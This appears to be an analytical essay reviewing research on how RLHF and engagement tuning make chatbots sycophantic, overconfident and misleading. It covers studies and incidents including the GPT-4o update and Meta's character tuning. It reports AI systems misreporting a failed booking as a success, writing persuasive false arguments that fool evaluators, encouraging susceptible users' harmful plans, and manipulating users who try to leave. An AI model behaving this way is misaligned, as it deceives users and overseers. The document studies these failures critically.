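To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the reward model adds b to an answer's score for assured wording, whether or not the answer is right. If two wrong answers differ only in their wording, training multiplies the odds of the assured one relative to the other by exp(b/β), which is about 4.5 if b/β = 1.5. If half of the model's wrong answers to a question were assured before training, 82% would be assured afterwards.

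Raters also reward correct answers, so suppose we add a smaller reward for being right, equal to 0.5 after dividing by β. If the model answered the question correctly 60% of the time before training, it now does so 71% of the time. But confident wrong answers also increase, from 20% of all answers to 24%.

Assured wording can also become a worse guide to accuracy. Suppose a model always gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and at first sounds assured on 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Users can learn something from its tone, because 78% of its assured answers are right. Training with the same credit for assured wording makes the model sound assured on 91% of its right answers and 66% of its wrong ones, so only 68% of its assured answers are right.

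This kind of training amplifies what a model already does. If only 2% of its wrong answers sounded assured at the start, the same credit would raise the figure to just 8%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same pattern for agreement with users' false beliefs. The shift is small when the starting model nearly always corrects the user, and larger when it is about as likely to agree as to correct. If raters preferred candour, the credit, b, would be negative and RLHF would make the model more candid.

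### Do raters favour agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

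Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored answers that endorsed the misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. These scores may have rewarded explanation as much as agreement, because the endorsements were persuasive texts, each the best of 4,096 attempts, whereas the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, although for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

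Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked, and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, those answers repeated such mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF can't have been its only source.

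Newer work gives a weaker and more uneven picture of raters' preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. These researchers, who did the work at Meta, a company that trains such models itself, used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied it to three sets of human choices:

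- the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used;
- Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own questions;
- Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

The chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user equally in most Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment comparisons, and in the largest group of comparisons in the Anthropic data. Where they differed, the chosen answer was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this margin came from cases in which the user was right.

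The datasets differ much more when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points and the Anthropic data by 3.4, while Community Alignment favoured disagreement by 2.3. Training a chatbot on Chatbot Arena votes would therefore reward it for telling people they had behaved well when they hadn't, while training on Community Alignment would slightly discourage this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these datasets, so they did not test how much these margins would affect a finished chatbot.

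How often raters prefer agreement doesn't fully determine whether training will favour it, because the reward model's scores also depend on the size of the majority in each comparison. In a made-up example, raters compare one agreeable answer with each of ten corrections. They prefer the agreeable answer to nine of the corrections by 60% to 40%, but prefer the tenth correction by 99% to 1%. The agreeable answer wins 54% of all votes, yet its score is slightly below the corrections' average. Shapira and colleagues prove the general version of this result.

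Researchers tested how reward models score answers that go along with users' mistakes. They took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average.

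When researchers kept the best-scoring of several answers, agreement with the user rose on questions where the scoring favoured it and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Approval training can therefore make the same model more candid on one question and more sycophantic on another. In their tests, the RLHF version of a model was more sycophantic overall than the version before RLHF. The questions were factual and had known answers, so correction should be relatively easy to reward.

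### When an AI system gives the ratings

Companies increasingly need ratings faster than people can supply them, and other AI models now provide some of them. The Claude 2 reward model was trained partly on AI judgements, although these concerned harmlessness. An AI judge has no feelings to flatter, but the written criteria it follows can still favour reassurance. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

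Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to satisfy an AI judge on each of 20 values, and trained it again with criteria that favoured the opposite. Every value led to more unwarranted agreement than its opposite did. On average, the model agreed unwarrantedly on 39.9% of test prompts when trained on the values, 36.9% when trained on their opposites, and 37.9% when trained with a neutral judge. The gap between values and opposites is small, but it was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it. The researchers had also chosen values likely to produce this effect. With 20 values picked at random, some increased unwarranted agreement and others reduced it.

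The same researchers tested 14 commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with messages designed to provoke unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Companies publish too little about their training to explain this range, but the best result shows that a widely used assistant need not be very sycophantic. On average, the models agreed wrongly with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. If this pattern holds outside the test, assistants least often correct the people who are least likely to question an answer.

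### Do raters favour certainty?

An answer can reassure users by omitting uncertainty, even if it doesn't agree with them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares how a reward model scores three kinds of wording. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements that emphasised certainty scored 0.82, and statements that expressed uncertainty scored −1.86. Human raters similarly marked down expressions of uncertainty and did not favour emphatic certainty.

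The credit b in the illustration may therefore reflect raters punishing "I'm not sure" more than rewarding bold claims. The effect on training is the same, because only the difference between two scores matters. But the resulting reassurance is harder for a user to notice. "Absolutely certain" might put a careful reader on guard, whereas a flat statement with the doubt removed looks like ordinary good writing. In the same study, the models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, and the earlier versions did the reverse.

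*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) isolates the effect of stated confidence more cleanly. The experiment used pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other, and attached a numerical confidence score to each answer. When two copies of the same answer carried different scores, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer in a pair carried the high score, the reward models picked it much more often than before.

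Here the text of the answer was identical, so better content cannot explain the preference. However, a number appended to an answer is an unusual form of reassurance. Both studies also date from 2024, and providers could have corrected their reward models since. The results are good evidence that ordinary preference data can produce a bias towards certainty, but weaker evidence of how strong that bias is in current products.

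### Tests that reward guessing

Training can push models towards confident answers without relying on human approval. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the accuracy tests on which providers compete make empty confidence worse. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They compare language models to students in a hard exam, who score better by guessing than by leaving a question blank.

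If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. A model tuned for such a test should therefore never admit ignorance. If the test instead deducted three points for each wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, and guessing would score better than admitting ignorance only when p was above 75%.

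Kalai and colleagues argue that models can be expected to make some false statements after the first stage of training, because a model that learns from text cannot always distinguish facts from plausible errors. They say these errors persist because tests are scored in ways that reward guessing. They want the main existing benchmarks to score uncertain answers differently, since adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else.

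If they are right, a model trained only to do well on exams, without human ratings, could present guesses as confidently as one tuned for approval. Exam training would reward guessing a specific date or dosage, but not praising the user's poem or changing a correct answer when the user objects. The lawyers' invented court cases look more like guesses than attempts to please the user.

### When the person giving approval cannot check

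Raters can reward accuracy only when they can see it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters can see very little of it. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In their simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the price. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves this unknown.

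Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8b claimed the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

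If the three situations are equally common, the assistant's claims that the product had the feature matched the information it had 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. It also made the claim about twice as often after training. The trained assistant behaves much like the provider in the earlier example who labels every answer "rely on this", though nobody designed it to do so. Meanwhile, satisfaction rose, and more than 80% of answers received the top rating.

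The training did not seem to confuse the model about the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, and those probabilities changed much less than its claims did. They are an imperfect measure of what a model "believes", but the result suggests that a model can represent the facts correctly and still report them unreliably to the user.

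The shop setting rewards false reassurance unusually strongly because the customer gives a rating before finding out what they bought. In a broader set of 2,400 advisory scenarios, the same kind of training increased four types of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and literally true but misleading statements, by about 8 to 10 percentage points each. This deterioration is real but far smaller than the one in the shop.

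### A contested experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether trained models deceive real people. They distinguish three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the automatic score used in training, which stands in for the second. If training raises the second reward without raising the first, people will believe the model has improved when it hasn't.

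Wen and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model specific to this task and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers lacked enough human ratings for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the people in their pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

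The 35 evaluators for the story questions were recruited through the freelance site Upwork, and many were teachers, writers or editors. The 10 evaluators for the programs were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they were seeing. They had three minutes for each story question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements.

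| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately than if they had guessed at random. Lack of effort does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier version's.

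The outputs suggest how the evaluators went wrong. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which even faulty programs now tended to pass. In one example, evaluators caught the error in the program written before training, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the errors in the one written after training, which passed 26.8%.

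This appears to be the strongest available evidence for claim 2. Wen and colleagues presented it as the result of standard practice, with no attempt to make the models misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to extend the experiment, and while rerunning it they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

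The reason was in the code, which cut off each story after a few hundred tokens (word fragments), although the average story had about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer, and it answered no for about 86–88% of questions. The reward model, which scored the model's arguments, saw none of the story. Training therefore could not teach the model to be right on most questions, but it could still teach it to write arguments that sounded right.

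Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model set out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When the model and the reward model can both see the evidence, training may reward correct answers more than answers that only sound correct.

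One of their own checks complicates this conclusion. When they restored the missing text problem but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They say "reward hacking" disappeared in this case, because they define it as a rising reward with falling accuracy. But claim 2 doesn't require accuracy to fall. A model could still mislead people if its arguments scored higher while its answers remained guesses. We don't know whether this one would have, because nobody showed its answers to human judges.

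Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming task, though they found that the code cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of the programs. Their criticism therefore does not overturn the finding that real people accepted more wrong outputs from these particular trained models. But that finding no longer supports the inference that ordinary RLHF, competently run, would do the same to a similar degree.

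The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, because human raters often work with limited information too. The published paper does not mention the cuts, and a company would normally regard them as a bug. Still, the argument has some force, because a rater with three minutes may be unable to verify a legal argument or a medical explanation, and a model may lack the facts of the user's case. Under those conditions persuasion is easier to learn than accuracy, so the flawed experiment may resemble some real training more closely than the repaired one does.

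Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial products. They doubt only that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

### Why feedback from users is different

A thumbs-up button costs a provider almost nothing and produces ratings for as long as people use the product. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated training on such ratings, using other AI models to play the users and supply their reactions. After each round, they retrained a Llama-3-8B chatbot to produce more of what had earned positive feedback and less of what had earned negative feedback.

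In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly to news of the error, so within a few rounds the chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about temptations such as drug use or violence. When users rewarded support for these plans, the chatbot learned to encourage them, despite its initial safety training.

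Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging harmful plans, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage such plans with those users and to behave properly with the others. It distinguished them using background information about each user. This information implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when those hints were left out.

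RLHF can train a model to encourage susceptible users even if they make up only 2% of all users. Suppose encouragement earns a reward of +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. If the model cannot tell them apart, encouragement earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, and training suppresses it. If the conversation reveals which kind of user is present, the RLHF formula applies to each conversation separately, so encouraging a susceptible user earns +1 however rare such users are. With too few examples a model may fail to learn the difference, but the negative rewards from the other 98% no longer outweigh the positive rewards from the 2%.

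A model rated by paid annotators typically has no information about who will rate an answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share on average, such as a dislike of hedging. By contrast, a user's own messages can reveal their hopes, fears and opinions, and a chatbot with memory may know much more. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who chat with the model themselves are more like users in this respect.

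Users also have a stake in the answer. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the crowdworkers who judged corrections did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and they mostly preferred the truth. Someone who hopes a symptom is harmless is a less neutral judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, partly because raters favour what they already believe. The Chatbot Arena figures are consistent with this conjecture, since people there vote on answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

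Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language may miss the problem. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbots' scores on these tests often hardly changed after training, and the scores of the therapy chatbot trained with 2% of users susceptible did not change at all. Adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour, which could falsely reassure the provider too. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot replaced false reports of success with subtler attempts to talk the user out of travelling.

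These experiments used only simulated users, who may have been easier to please than real people. The chatbots were small by current standards, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. There is less evidence from real products, but it is more direct. The best-known case is the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

People usually press the thumbs-up button just after reading an answer, before they have found out whether it was right. If they gave feedback later, it could in principle be better than an annotator's. A traveller eventually finds out whether there is a seat on the plane, and a programmer finds out whether the code runs, but an annotator moves on to the next pair of answers without finding out.

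## What happened when chatbots were tuned for engagement?

The experiments on user feedback described so far relied on simulated users. Several companies have tuned chatbots on the behaviour of real users, and some have published the results. These companies usually report how much people used the chatbot, but seldom how often it was right. Their results are therefore good evidence that optimising for engagement increases use, but much weaker evidence that it creates a false sense of security.

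### Chai's reward for staying and coming back

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbot more engaging without retraining it. The chatbot, a version of the language model GPT-J 6B, wrote four replies to each message. A smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

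Irvine and colleagues trained versions of a reward model on users' behaviour. One predicted whether a user would keep talking, another whether they would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether they would do both. The researchers tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

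| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% rise would bring the figure to 13%. The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, so a company can get quite different chatbots depending on which engagement measure it picks.

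Users' star ratings were less useful to Chai than their behaviour. A reward model that predicted whether users would give the top rating of four stars increased conversation length by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. About 84% of ratings were four stars, so they were probably a poor guide to which replies users liked best.

None of these tests measured accuracy. A reply might have kept people talking because it was funny, flirtatious, comforting or in character, and the experiments don't distinguish between these. It is often unclear what would count as an accurate reply from a fictional character. The paper is also rough in places, with a few minor results still printed as "X%". It shows that a simple filter can change people's habits within a month. If we count use as a reward, this supports claim 3, that users reward the result of such optimisation, but it doesn't show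 that they trusted the chatbot more than it deserved.

Irvine and colleagues say they set out to raise Chai's engagement and retention. OpenAI's motive is harder to determine.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has explained this update twice. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had aimed to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective, and attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a blog entry, *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) recalled calling that account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed.

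OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals score each answer during training for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

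A modest change in how training signals are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and users' ratings 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it trails by 0.2 points, so training favours the flattering answer. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts do not include the real weights.

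OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat, generally looked good before launch. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable test results. It launched the update, and later said this was the wrong decision.

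Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the winning version was called HH inside the company. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. If the employees are right, though, the warning was more specific than OpenAI suggests.

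OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, to reduce the flattery, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

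The correction was fast but incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already complained publicly about the problem in "the last couple of" updates. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. When an update makes a model both more flattering and more capable, a provider may accept some flattery to keep the new capability, and its accuracy tests will show only an improvement.

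GG's sycophancy also complicates OpenAI's explanation, because the new reward signal can't have caused a fault that the earlier version already had. However, OpenAI wrote in its first account that it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, so users' approval may have influenced GG in some other way. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares versions trained with and without the ratings. User feedback probably contributed to the problem, but we can't say how much.

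The GPT-4o update comes closest to a false sense of security among the cases in which companies tuned a chatbot on users' reactions. The model praised poor ideas, and OpenAI admits that it also validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. Someone who believed it would have misjudged their own situation. But neither account gives figures for accuracy or sycophancy before and after the update, or measures whether users believed the praise and took fewer precautions. The people who complained had plainly recognised the flattery, but we know less about those who didn't complain.

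OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to testers' impressions, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. When it used feedback, it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help, but only where users eventually discover a mistake.

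### Return visits as a measure of success at OpenAI

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told them that this was controversial at the time because OpenAI's researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations, not how many people used them. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company.

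OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This argument is reasonable for a tool that people use to fix spreadsheets, but weaker for conversations about feelings or grand ideas, where people may return for companionship. OpenAI's own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but even then, heavy use is poor evidence that it is doing them good.

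In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

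The 5% goal is the most direct evidence in this reporting that OpenAI set targets for engagement. The goal did not include a method, and staff could have met it with a faster or more accurate product. Concluding that OpenAI wanted a more flattering chatbot would require inferring its motive, and the company's work on tests for sycophancy is evidence against that conclusion.

Users' complaints about GPT-5 show that they were attached to GPT-4o's manner, but not whether they had overestimated its accuracy. The complaints matter for claim 6, that experience and competition fail to correct the problem, because they show that a provider can lose goodwill by making its chatbot less reassuring.

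### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Engineers at Meta ran the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts, changing only the weight given to users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings.

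The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, scored by models that had learned from expert annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the second received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more than the first.

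The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and both versions trained on hearts also scored worse on safety. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety were maintained, but the version with the 28% rise lost more helpfulness than the other. They also found that pushing too hard for hearts produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

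This is good evidence for part of claim 2, that optimising for approval raises reassurance faster than reliability. Giving approval more weight made the chatbot sound warmer, while its helpfulness score fell. But that score is a model's prediction of what annotators would prefer, so a reply can score lower without being false. A bubbly reply also doesn't necessarily create a false sense of security, since someone who asks for a birthday poem isn't misled by a cheerful answer.

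Users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing. A 28% increase therefore means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The training also changed the tone for people who never pressed the button and who may have been asking about medicine or tax. The reward model tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since people seldom put a heart on them. Han and colleagues warn that, used alone, the reward model would mostly reward a positive tone, and they recommend combining it with other checks, including factual accuracy.

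### Fifteen versions of Meta's social characters

The fullest disclosure so far came in March 2026, when *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) described how Meta had tuned the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. The researchers measured its breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and its depth, which is the amount of use among people who used them at all.

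Meta produced 15 versions of a chatbot, starting from its Llama 3.1 model. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned from their choices. Other models predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and helped to select training examples. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators because they found users' behaviour too noisy. The annotators were told to pick engaging replies, whereas paid raters sometimes serve as a safeguard against pleasing users too much.

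After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the existing one for seven days. Seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception, version 12, did no better on breadth and 2.9% worse on depth, although the reward model had scored its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard for the reward model's scores, and decided to keep the share of comparisons a new version wins below 65% in future.

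Meta corrected a tuning mistake within a week in response to users' behaviour. That mistake had reduced engagement, so a version that increased engagement by agreeing with people's errors would have passed the same test.

Unlike Chai, Meta also published accuracy scores. The table shows five of the eight tests used to compare version 7, the last before the launch, with Meta's general-purpose model of the same size.

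| Test | General-purpose Llama 3 70B | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% |

Version 7 scored lower on all eight tests. Over the whole project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The repeated rounds of tuning for engagement probably didn't cause most of the gap in test scores, because most scores were stable or improving between versions 2 and 7. The gap may exist because a model trained on conversation gets less training in mathematics and programming. The results therefore don't clearly show that tuning for engagement made the chatbot more reassuring and less reliable, which would be a stronger effect than claim 2 predicts.

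Some of the other changes were improvements. In conversations with users, the characters' refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5%, and they lectured people less often. Nie and colleagues describe the more positive replies as uplifting and supportive, but their measure does not show whether the support was deserved, and none of the characteristics they list records whether users believed what a character told them. People who want to chat with a pirate character may not care how well it does algebra, but the lower scores would matter to someone who asked it a serious question and judged the answer by its warmth.

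### When users try to say goodbye

Outsiders can often see how companion apps behave but not how they were trained. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss or ignoring the farewell.

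In five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. Including it brings the overall share to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit the moment of farewell. These companies have a financial interest in longer sessions, but the audit can't show that they trained or instructed their chatbots to prevent people from leaving. The researchers say they don't know whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. On three of the apps they also talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so a clingy reply may reflect how somebody wrote the character. Chai, whose experiments with engagement are public, had the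 lowest share of these replies among the five apps. Its system may have changed since 2023, and its rivals may optimise just as hard, but we can't infer how a company trained its chatbot from how often its replies press people to stay.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether such replies work. They asked 1,161 American adults to talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative replies modelled on those in the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

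| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

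The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages after the hint. It is so large partly because hardly anyone writes back after a neutral goodbye, and because people had to write back to learn what the "one more thing" was. The hint kept people for about 80 extra seconds. A second experiment with 1,160 people found much the same effect whether the earlier conversation had lasted 5 or 15 minutes, so the hint worked even on people who had used the chatbot only briefly.

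Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped to explain the extra messages they sent after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had pretended to hold them by the arm.

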